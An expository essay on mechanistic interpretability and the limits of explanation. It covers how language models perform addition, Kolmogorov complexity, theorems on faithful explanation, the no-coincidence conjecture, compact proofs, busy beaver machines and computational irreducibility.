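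In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models add with a version of the clock algorithm. The models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix, which records the number's size and its position on several circles. One circle repeats every 10 numbers, so 5, 15 and 25 share a position on it. Other circles repeat every 2, 5 or 100. The models combine the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum.

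Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its models from 2024, added 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying a one. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, so a model's own account is poor evidence about which algorithm it uses.

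These findings conflict less than they seem to. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 could be one of Nikankin's heuristics, since it follows a simple pattern. Its activity also repeats every 10, so it could be part of one of Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles, and of the path that works out the last digit. Circles that repeat every 100 would similarly help estimate the sum's size. If so, one study describes individual units, another what many units do together, and the third the main stages of the calculation.

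Some researchers still disagree about whether a collection of heuristics counts as an algorithm. Such a collection may have gaps that a general algorithm wouldn't. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, looked for these gaps in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Sun divided sums into 64 types by how many digits, from one to eight, each of the two numbers had. For each type, Sun measured how much each of the model's roughly 79,000 connections mattered, and compared the results across types.

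The 64 types of sum fell into about five families. For example, sums with a longer first number relied on different connections from sums with a longer second number. In some cases, the model's accuracy changed by more than 20% when the longer number came second instead of first. The order of the numbers makes no difference to someone who adds by carrying. However, the number of families depends on how similar two types have to be to be grouped together. All 64 types form a single family under a looser standard, and each type forms its own under a strict enough one. The change in accuracy is therefore clearer evidence against a fully general algorithm than the number of families.

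### Months, weekdays and ordinary sums

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of arithmetic in a language model so far, examined Llama 3.1 8B, the model that seemed to have a carry variable. It found that the model uses ordinary addition to work out which month comes six months after August. August is the eighth month, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Because the model arranges the months in a circle, it was reasonable to expect it to move around that circle instead, as a clock network would.

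Researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the month, the number of months to add, and the answer. The month and the number to add were available just before the eighteenth layer's units, and the answer appeared just after them. The same was true for questions about weekdays and hours, and for plain sums.

The researchers then swapped activations between different kinds of question. When they inserted the activations for the answer to "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to reply "February", about as reliably as it normally answers questions about months. They also inserted the activations from "six months after August" into a plain sum. In over 60% of such swaps, the model gave the expected number (14 in this example) or that number plus 100. It also distinguished 3 from 15, though both correspond to March, which it could not have done if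 it had been moving around a circle of months.

Swaps like these are stronger evidence than the one behind the false carry variable. Feucht and colleagues trained the alignment separately for each kind of question, so the training did not force an answer from a plain sum to make sense as a month. They also used only linear maps, which can mislead but are less likely to do the task themselves.

The explanation also accounts for some of the model's mistakes. The model often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", where the answer is in a later year. When Feucht and colleagues moved the activations from such failures into a plain sum, the model gave the correct total 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, such as 30 (10 + 20) into June.

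Most of the addition seems to involve 28 units, about 0.2% of those in that layer. They work in groups, each handling circles that repeat at one interval, such as every 2, 5 or 10. These intervals suit decimal numbers, not months or weekdays. Each unit also responds to particular sums, so the 28 units fit both the trigonometric description and, at least loosely, the heuristic one. A procedure like this never carries a one, which would help explain why deleting the supposed carry variable did so little harm.

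Feucht and colleagues could also change the model's answer by moving its activations around these circles, but only when they made the signal ten times stronger than normal. They take this to mean that other parts of the model may also influence the answer. All the language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do addition differently.

### Starting with an algorithm instead of looking for one

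Researchers could avoid some of this work by giving a network an algorithm before training it. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* with networks that classify photographs of textures, such as stripes or dots.

Zhang and colleagues started with a known procedure, the scattering transform. It slides small ripple patterns called wavelets over an image and measures how strongly each part matches each ripple. It then applies more wavelets to the results and averages over larger areas. This gives a list of numbers describing the texture, such as how much fine detail runs in each direction. They set a network's weights so that it carried out exactly this procedure, with one more layer to choose the category. They then trained the network, in some cases with a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values.

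On one collection of textures, training only the final layer gave an accuracy of 35.4%. Training the whole network without a penalty raised this to 43.3%, and training it with the strongest penalty gave 40.8%. A network with the same architecture but random starting weights reached 34.1%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the original algorithm still described the trained networks by checking whether their filters, the patterns a network slides over an image, were still wavelets. With the strongest penalty, the filters' directions and widths had hardly changed. Without the penalty, they had changed much more on three of the four image collections. The network that started from random weights didn't develop wavelets at all. The algorithm therefore remained because the researchers had built it in and limited how much training changed it, not because this kind of network naturally finds it.

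These checks could also miss some changes, because training allowed the networks to combine information in ways the original procedure did not, and a filter can keep its shape while the network starts using its output differently. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the trained network roughly keeps its original interpretation. On this collection of textures, the network with the most freedom to depart from the algorithm was also the most accurate.

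### How much the recovered algorithms explain

Researchers have used several measures of how much of a network's behaviour an algorithm accounts for, and these can give very different impressions. For every pair of numbers, Nanda and colleagues compared the scores their algorithm predicted for all 113 answers with the scores the network gave. The algorithm accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

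A wrong algorithm can also do well on this measure. When Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on their constant-attention network, one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. The two formulas share a factor, so the clock formula matches much of the pattern even in a network that doesn't use it. Figures like these are most useful for comparing rival algorithms. Even an algorithm that scores 95% may have the intermediate steps wrong, as the later dispute over how the clock network combines its inputs shows.

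Researchers can also replace parts of the network with the corresponding steps of the algorithm. Of the 512 units in their network, Nanda and colleagues found 433 that closely followed a simple formula based on one of the five circles, leaving 79 unexplained. Replacing all 433 with their formulas increased the network's error by only 3%, from an already tiny value, and didn't change its accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the outputs, because the rest of the network has to work with the replacements.

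In a stricter test, the researchers kept only the parts of the units' activity that the algorithm uses for the combined angle, and the network's error fell by 77%. The algorithm therefore describes the network's successes better than its small errors. To know when the network would go wrong, a researcher would need to study what the algorithm leaves out.

For language models, the figures are lower and apply to narrower behaviour. Feucht and colleagues swapped a model's internal answer to a plain sum into its processing of a question about months, weekdays or hours, and the model gave the expected reply at least 40% of the time. Without these swaps, the model correctly answers 82% of the simpler questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours, so much of its success on some questions remains unexplained. Some of the gap may arise because the swaps put the model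 into states it wouldn't normally reach.

None of these studies measured how much of what a language model does follows an algorithm that someone has recovered. The nearest thing to an estimate comes from the Anthropic researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful explanations captured only part of what the model was doing. They chose the prompts themselves, so the share could be quite different in ordinary use.

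## Systems with no description much shorter than themselves

Better tools might explain more of what language models do, but some of it may have no explanation much shorter than the models themselves. Mathematicians can describe this possibility precisely.

### The shortest program for an object

If we write "01" a million times, the text has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it. If we toss a coin two million times and write down a 0 or 1 for each toss, almost certainly no short program can print the results. The shortest way to print them is to put all of them in the program.

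The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It is tiny for the repeated "01" and about two million bits for the coin tosses. Switching programming languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, because we can run a program from one language in another by adding an interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the object.

Most texts, like a typical record of coin tosses, have no description much shorter than themselves. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings: four of two bits, two of one bit and the empty string. Each program can print only one text before it stops, so at least one three-bit string has no program shorter than itself.

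The shortage is much worse if we ask for a larger saving. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, but only 2⁹⁸¹ − 1 strings of 980 bits or fewer, so fewer than one in 524,288 (2¹⁹) of the longer strings can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter. The same limit applies to strings of a million bits, where a 20-bit saving is negligible. Programs are also strings of bits, so in a language where every string is a program, fewer than one in 500,000 programs of a given length can be described in at least 20 fewer bits.

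### Which programs have a succinct algorithm

*Mathematical Informatics* uses this kind of counting to study which programs have a useful algorithm. An algorithm counts as succinct if its length is within a chosen bound, which can be any function that grows more slowly than the program's size. If the bound is the square root, a program of a million bits has a succinct algorithm only if it implements some algorithm of at most 1,000 bits. Seiller concludes that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as programs get longer.

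The empty one-step algorithm "compute this function" seems to refute the claim that some systems have no description much shorter than themselves. Seiller's definition of implementation lets a whole program replace the algorithm's single arrow, so every program implements an algorithm of the same small size. Requiring the arrow's label to name an operation from an abstract data structure doesn't avoid this problem, because one of Seiller's examples of such a structure includes every computable function on whole numbers.

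Seiller, discussing Kolmogorov complexity, assumes "a fixed implementation procedure" for turning the algorithm into the program, which suggests a repair. We have to fix the list of operations, and the code that carries out each one, before we look at any program. Each algorithm then produces exactly one program. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ algorithms of 1,000 bits or fewer, so they can produce only a negligible share of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs of a million bits. "Compute this function" is still a short algorithm if the function is on our list, but no list fixed in advance can cover most programs.

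With this repair the result is correct, but it concerns a program's text, not its behaviour. Suppose a language has an eight-bit instruction for "stop", and the machine ignores everything after it. One in 256 programs starts with this instruction. They all do nothing, which is easy to describe, although almost none of their texts can be shortened much. Similarly, changing the last few digits of a neural network's weight often makes no noticeable difference to the output, so a network could follow a short algorithm even if nobody could compress its exact weights.

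### A limit on completely faithful explanations

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) avoid this problem by considering what an AI system does rather than how it is written down. They prove that four conditions can't all hold: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired accuracy. A network's code and weights meet this standard. But 7 billion weights of eight bits each take up 56 billion bits, and someone who read English day and night would get through only about 4 billion bits a year. Suzuki and Wang assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, and don't try to define interpretability.

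They measure performance by how much probability the system gives to the right answer. If the probability is 1/8, the system's "surprise" at the right answer is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and if it is certain of the right answer, its surprise is zero. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the system gives answer y to question x. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x, and let ℓ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to x. Then

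−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the question or the answer. Apart from this constant and the small logarithmic term, the surprise and the length of the explanation must add up to at least the complexity of the right answer. The same is true of their averages over many questions.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the answer. With the explanation, a computer can calculate how likely the system is to give each answer. A standard coding method then gives each answer a codeword about as long as its surprise, so likely answers get short codewords. A program that contains the explanation and the codeword for the right answer can print that answer, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program that prints it.

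For example, suppose the task is to recite a particular list of 1,000 random digits, which has a complexity of about 3,320 bits. A system that always recites it correctly has no surprise, so its explanation must be about 3,320 bits long, enough to include the whole list. If the system recites the first half correctly but picks the rest at random, its surprise is about 1,660 bits, and the explanation can be half as long.

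A complex answer doesn't always require a long explanation. A typical result of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, and even a perfect model of the coin-tosser leaves 1,000 bits of surprise in the result. But "every sequence is equally likely" explains the coin-tosser completely. Sums don't require a long explanation either, because a short program can work out the answer from the question.

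### How much the theorem rules out

A program can always print an answer by containing it, so C(y|x) can't be much larger than the length of the answer. The theorem therefore never requires the explanation of a single answer to be much longer than the answer. A 300-word answer is about 12,000 bits, so the theorem allows a complete explanation about a page long. For the mammogram classifier, which chooses between four categories, an answer is only two bits, and the constant c could easily reduce the minimum length to zero.

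Suzuki and Wang add that a global explanation, which covers every question, must be roughly as long as the longest explanation for a single question. If that explanation is as long as a book, the global one need only be about as long.

We can get a stronger limit by treating a whole exam as one question. Suppose the exam has a million questions about unrelated facts, and each answer is one of 1,024 equally likely options, so each answer carries 10 bits. Together the answers have a complexity of about 10 million bits. A global explanation of a system that gets them all right must be at least that long, which is at least 250,000 words of English, because the same explanation has to account for every answer. This supports Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about finding a short account of a network that encodes information about balloons and clowns.

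The minimum length of a real language model's explanation depends on how much unrelated information the model has learned, which the theorem doesn't determine. Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can calculate the complexity of such an environment in practice. They suggest that it is high, on the grounds that nobody could make computers write well before large language models. This is a reasonable guess, but there may be a shorter program that nobody has found.

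Their assumption that long explanations aren't interpretable is also questionable. People can understand any article in an encyclopedia without memorising the whole thing. An explanation of 250,000 words might be usable in the same way, if each part made sense without the rest.

The theorem does not limit partial explanations, and Suzuki and Wang recommend them. They say researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and regulators should assume that explanations will be incomplete.

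The inequality does show what we lose if we use a short explanation as a substitute for the system. The substitute is a simpler system with its own explanation, so the same inequality applies to it. If we can describe it in 1 million bits, its total surprise on the exam must be at least about 9 million bits. It will do badly on many questions, but we can't tell from the inequality which ones. Its mistakes may be harmless if the questions are about the populations of small towns, but not if they are about when the system will do something dangerous.

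### Trained networks are not random programs

The counting argument applies to programs picked at random, and training doesn't pick networks at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises must have learned some of the structure in its training data, and they identify structure with compressibility. For example, we can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions with an equation and a starting position. A network can learn regularities like this from data about the world. A network trained on random data may memorise the data, but there is no regularity to generalise from.

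Success on new inputs is therefore some evidence of a short description. A table of answers for the 113-hour clock would have 12,769 entries and take about 87,000 bits, while the rule for modular addition takes one line. But a network can compute a simple function in a complicated way, for example by combining many partial rules that happen to agree.

A short description may also explain very little. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. A better example is the code that trained the network. Rerunning it with the same data, random seed and order of calculations reproduces every weight. For the clock network, this takes perhaps a few pages of code, because the data are just sums, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is far lower than the size of its weights would suggest. But that code doesn't describe the network's method,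 adding angles on a circle. For a large language model, this kind of description usually isn't even short, because the training text is larger than the weights.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism goes beyond compressibility because it is about human understanding. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important about how such a network behaves, given enough time, concise explanations and aids such as external memory. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The alternative is that networks rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", which no explanation could convey to a person.

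They offer no arguments that the principle is true, and ask others to make it precise and then prove or refute it. They do argue that interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weak form holds, but that is only a reason to hope the principle is true, not evidence that it is. The counting argument doesn't refute it, because nearly all the programs it counts are random strings that solve no problem.

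### A reason for every coincidence

*A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gives a different reason to expect explanations. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect a reason, even if they couldn't prove it. A trained network does far better on its training data than a random network, and the Center thinks there must be a reason for that too.

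The Center makes the idea precise using reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. Suppose a circuit has 30-bit inputs and outputs. About a million of its inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of finding none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is practically zero. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has none, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

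The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that every circuit with this property has it for a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there is a checking program that takes a circuit and a hint. For every circuit with the property, some hint makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no hint does. The program's running time and the hint's length must grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size, such as its square.

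If the program had to reject every circuit without the property, rather than 99% of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The Center first considered a different property, outputting 1 for every input, but a program could check for that by trying a few random inputs, without any hint or understanding of the circuit.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that if the conjecture is true, that is evidence that rare behaviour comes with structure we can detect. If it is false, circuits that nobody can make sense of may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

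They also take a step towards testing the idea on neural networks. Their proposed coincidence is that no input in a given set produces an output made up entirely of negative numbers. This is surprising only if the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They show that very wide networks with random weights have this near-independence, at suitable settings and depths, only if the activation function is non-linear and averages zero when its input follows a standard normal distribution. ReLU fails because it is never negative, and the outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU fixes this. However, these networks are untrained, so the results might not carry over to trained ones.

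Even if the conjecture is true, the explanations may not be short. A hint can be longer than the circuit, although the Alignment Research Center suspects that hints not much longer than the circuit would be enough. The Center's *Competing with sampling* later stated that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The Center wants explanations that an algorithm can use, for example to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew about the three events could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

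The Center also expects explanations to leave something out. One of its examples is a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only ten affect the output. The circuit outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. An explanation can greatly simplify the circuit by showing that the other 90 bits don't matter. But the 49% is purely due to chance, so we can only find it by trying the combinations.

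### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

In 2024 Jason Gross and others proposed testing an explanation by using it to prove how accurate a network is. We can always prove this by running the network on every input. For a network that picks the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. If we know that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, we can use a shorter proof. Roughly speaking, we check how much more it attends to the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, check how well it copies each of the 64 numbers, and combine the results. This takes much less computation, but it may guarantee a lower accuracy than the network has, because we have to assume the worst about anything we haven't checked.

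Gross and others tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network. When an explanation matched the network more closely, the proof could guarantee higher accuracy. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. A short proof can't list these errors, so it has to allow for the largest possible error in each part of the network, and the allowances add up. Like the 49% in the Center's example, these errors affect the result but have no shorter description.

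In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs promising because they reward several qualities of a good explanation at once. Simplicity alone is hard to judge because we could measure it by the number of entities an explanation mentions, the bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. A compact proof measures how much the explanation reduces the checking required and how much accuracy it can guarantee.

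Compact proofs can also help settle disagreements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams that published incompatible explanations of how networks learned to combine rearrangements of objects, such as swapping the first two and then reversing the order. Wilson Wu and others proposed a more complete explanation and turned it into a proof. For five objects, checking the proof took about a third as long as trying every pair of rearrangements. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. *Modular addition without black-boxes*, which explained how a layer of the pizza network doubles an angle, also aimed for a guarantee that would be quick to check.

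All these networks are small enough to test on every input, so nobody needs the proofs to find out how accurate the networks are. Testing a language model on every input is impossible, so a compact proof would be far more valuable, but it would also have to allow for far more patternless errors.

### Evidence that a network is or isn't compressible

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so we can't rely on calculating a network's directly. Suppose such a program existed and was 100,000 bits long. A second program could use it to go through all possible texts in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. This would take only a few extra lines, so the second program might be 101,000 bits long. But by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can print that text, so the first program can't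 exist.

We also cannot find the shortest program by trying all the short ones, because some of them run forever, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually print the right text or never stop.

We can show that an object is compressible by finding a short program for it, but proving that no such program exists is much harder. Gregory Chaitin showed that every consistent set of axioms has a complexity limit, and no proof from those axioms can show that a particular object exceeds it. So we can know that nearly all long strings are incompressible and still be unable to prove it for any one of them.

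To show that a network is compressible, then, researchers have to produce a short description and check that it works. They can test it on new inputs, replace parts of the network with the corresponding formulas, or use it in a compact proof. By the square-root standard, a network of 56 billion bits counts as compressible only if it has a description of at most about 237,000 bits, roughly 6,000 words of English. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would still leave 28 billion bits.

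Failing to find a short description is weak evidence that none exists, as the networks that multiply on a clock showed. Networks that have learned random data provide better evidence. Suppose researchers label 50,000 photographs by rolling a ten-sided die, then train a network until it gets every label right. The labels contain about 166,000 bits of information and almost certainly have no much shorter description, so any description that reproduces the network's answers must be at least about that long. Researchers could estimate a rough minimum length for a complete description of an ordinary language model from the number of unrelated facts it reliably recalls.

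This minimum applies to the network's abilities taken together, not to each one. To study a single ability, researchers could lengthen its description step by step and measure how much their predictions improve. If a few lines are enough to predict nearly all the answers, the ability is compressible. If each new line accounts for only a few more answers, the network may be using something closer to a list, or the researchers may be describing it in the wrong terms.

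## Systems whose behaviour cannot be predicted faster than by running them

We can't always predict what a system will do from a short description of it. Some programs take up only a few lines and anyone can check each of their steps, yet nobody knows whether they will ever stop. In 1936 Turing proved that no method can answer this question for every program.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

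Suppose someone claims to have written a tester that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly whether the program would eventually stop on that input. We could then write another program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses the tester to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D goes into an endless loop if the result is yes and stops if it is no.

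Now we run D on its own text. If the tester outputs that D will stop, D loops forever, and if it outputs that D will loop forever, D stops. The tester is wrong either way, so no tester can be right about every program.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result from stopping to properties of the function a program computes. Rice's theorem states that if some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no program can decide, for every program, whether its function has that property. One such property is giving 2x + 2 for every x. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and then, if P stops, returns 2x + 2 for its input x. The new program computes 2x + 2 exactly when P stops, so a reliable test for whether a program computes 2x + 2 would also solve the halting problem.

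Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, so we can still decide whether a program has more than 100 lines, or whether it stops within 1,000 steps on a given input. We can also often prove what a particular program computes, as students do for mergesort, but no single method works for all programs.

Curtis-Trudel (2023), in *Mathematical Explanation in Computer Science*, illustrates the theorem's practical consequences with compilers, which translate programs from one language to another and often try to shorten them. A perfect compiler would always produce the smallest program with the same behaviour. For a program that never stops, this is a single line that jumps back to itself. Anyone with a perfect compiler could therefore identify the programs that never stop. The theorem rules this out, so nobody can write such a compiler.

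### Small machines that run for a long time

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that shows how soon these difficulties begin. In the game, S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state Turing machine that reads and writes only 0 and 1, starts on a tape full of zeros, and eventually stops. A program that could calculate S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem for these machines, because an n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop. No program can solve that problem, so none can calculate S(n) for every n.

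People can still work out individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that no other five-state machine runs for longer before stopping. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which covers 181,385,789 machines and which the proof checker Coq verified.

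The hard part was proving that machines never stop, since running them can't show this. In most cases the collaborators found a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point but none in which it stops. Every step from a situation in the set leads to another in the set, so the machine runs forever. Programs found such sets for nearly all the machines that needed them, but 13 machines required individual proofs. One of these behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. No computer could run it that far, so nobody could have observed the pattern that the proof predicts.

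The record-holding machine also has a much shorter explanation than its 47 million steps. Pascal Michel showed that it repeatedly applies a simple rule to a number x, which starts at 0:

- If x is a multiple of 3, replace it with (5x + 18)/3.
- If dividing x by 3 leaves 1, replace it with (5x + 22)/3.
- If dividing x by 3 leaves 2, stop.

This gives 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on, until after 14 rounds x is 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The algorithm explains what the machine is doing during all those steps, but there seems to be no better explanation for why it lasts exactly 14 rounds than the arithmetic itself.

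Some six-state machines follow similar rules that nobody has been able to predict. One, called Antihydra, starts with x = 8. If x is even, it becomes 3x/2, and if x is odd, it becomes (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine stops only if the odd numbers in this sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If each number were equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, according to Blanchard and colleagues. But a proof that the machine never stops would have to rule this out completely, and the rule resembles the Collatz problem, which is notoriously hard.

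BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed the six-state problem as unsolved in November 2026, although BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that AI systems had recently helped to settle more of the individual machines. The longest-running six-state machine known to stop takes more steps than anyone could write out. Its step count exceeds the last of three towers of powers of ten. The first tower has eight tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on), and each of the next two has as many tens as the value of the tower before it. Nobody will ever run this machine to the end, so we know that it stops only because someone found a shortcut.

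### Machines that set theory cannot decide

For larger machines, it may be impossible to prove whether they stop. Mathematicians have built a Turing machine that goes through all proofs from ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But in that case no proof from ZF can show that it does, because such a proof would also establish that ZF is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

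In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit machine that set theory can't show to run forever. It had 7,910 states and tested a statement about graphs that, according to the mathematician Harvey Friedman, the axioms can't prove, rather than looking for a proof that 0 = 1. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 states by August 2025, and the number then fell to 335, 254, 230 and 215 within eleven days of October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, and ChatGPT helped to find those with 254 and 230 states. Adding the axiom of choice, which gives the more familiar system ZFC, doesn't change which machines the axioms can show to run forever.

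One way to make the machine smaller is to have it search for contradictions in a simpler theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that the theory used for the 230-state machine seems to need only one axiom scheme, a template that generates infinitely many axioms.

ZF can settle the value of S(5), but not the value of S(n) once n reaches 215. Aaronson has conjectured that the true boundary is no higher than 20.

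### Rule 110 and computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram argued in 2002 that such limits are common in nature as well as in mathematics. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In the simplest ones, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Rule 110 works as follows:

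- A cell that is 0 copies its right-hand neighbour.
- A cell that is 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are 1, in which case it becomes 0.

Starting from a single 1, the first seven steps are:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |

For example, the middle 1 in step 2 has a 1 on each side, so it becomes 0 in step 3. The pattern keeps growing to the left, with some stretches that are regular and some that look disordered. We seem to have to run the rule to find out what a cell will be after a million steps.

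Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to predict it takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". No elementary cellular automaton literally meets this definition, because we could make a table showing what each of the 32 possible groups of five cells does to its middle cell over two steps, and use it to skip every other row. The claim that an automaton is irreducible is more plausible if it means that no method takes *substantially* less computation. But Wolfram gave no formal proof, and Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) complains in *Setting the Demons Loose* that Wolfram didn't say exactly what counts as a step.

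A complicated pattern doesn't show that a process is irreducible. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. The result can look random, and Wolfram's classification puts Rule 90 in the same class as rules that he thinks have no shortcut. Yet after two steps, each cell depends in the same way on the cells two places away, and the same pattern holds for four steps, eight steps and every higher power of two. We can therefore find a cell's value after 1,000 steps by jumping ahead 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps, using only 64 cells of the starting row.

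### What is proved about Rule 110

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, which means that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. The halting problem therefore applies to it, so no program can decide, for every starting row, whether a computation running on Rule 110 will ever finish.

We can't infer from universality how hard it is to predict a fixed number of steps. A cell's value after t steps depends on 2t + 1 cells in the starting row, and computing it directly takes t² cell updates, or a million for 1,000 steps. *Life Without Death is P-complete* (2018) explains that a parallel computer that updates a whole row at once needs only about t steps, or 1,000 in this case. In a fast parallel method, the number of steps would be closer to the logarithm of t, which is about 10, or to some fixed power of that logarithm.

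Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete, which means that a very fast parallel method for doing it probably doesn't exist. They did this by showing that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine without the exponential slowdown of the earlier simulation. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. If any P-complete problem has a very fast parallel method, then so does every problem in P. Most computer scientists think that some problems in P have no such method, but nobody has proved it.

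Even if they are right, Rule 110 might still have a lesser shortcut, such as a parallel method that takes √t steps, or an ordinary program that needs t^1.5 updates instead of t². In a note on Wolfram Science, the website for his book, Wolfram writes that he strongly suspects Rules 30 and 110 have no fast parallel method, but that there is no known way to establish this. He agrees that rules like Rule 90 do have one.

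Wolfram's broader claim is much less certain. He conjectures that almost any process that doesn't settle into a constant or repeating pattern is universal, including processes in nature. Few cellular automata have been shown to be universal, and it isn't clear that natural processes are cellular automata.

### Emergence and the standards of prediction

The philosopher Mark Bedau used irreducibility to explain emergence, the appearance of large-scale behaviour that seems surprising even when we know how the parts work. He calls behaviour weakly emergent if we can derive it only by simulating the system's small-scale interactions. We can calculate the position of an ideal pendulum at any time from a formula, without following its earlier swings. There seems to be no such formula for the ball in a pinball machine. The ball obeys ordinary physics, but on Bedau's account, even a being with unlimited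 intelligence would have to simulate its path to predict where it will go.

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility doesn't support such a strong conclusion. He considers several ways of making the idea precise and finds that each one rules out prediction only by the strictest standards:

- If irreducibility comes from the halting problem, it rules out a single method that works in every case. Separate methods might still cover most cases.
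- If it means that no method's running time grows more slowly, it guarantees nothing about short periods. One method may need 2ⁿ − 1 steps and another 100n. The second is far better in the long run, but for n = 5 they need 31 and 500.
- If it means that finding the exact answer is intractable, a good approximation may still be easy to find.

Scientists don't use such strict standards. They count a weather forecast as successful if it is right often enough, with suitable confidence, for the next few days. If Bedau means perfect prediction, then every natural process is unpredictable, and a pendulum's motion is as emergent as a pinball's. If he means prediction that is good enough, then irreducibility doesn't prevent it. Bedau has also suggested that emergence comes in degrees, and Paul Hovda tried to measure it by the amount of simulation required, but he acknowledged that this amount depends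 on how one describes the system and counts the steps.

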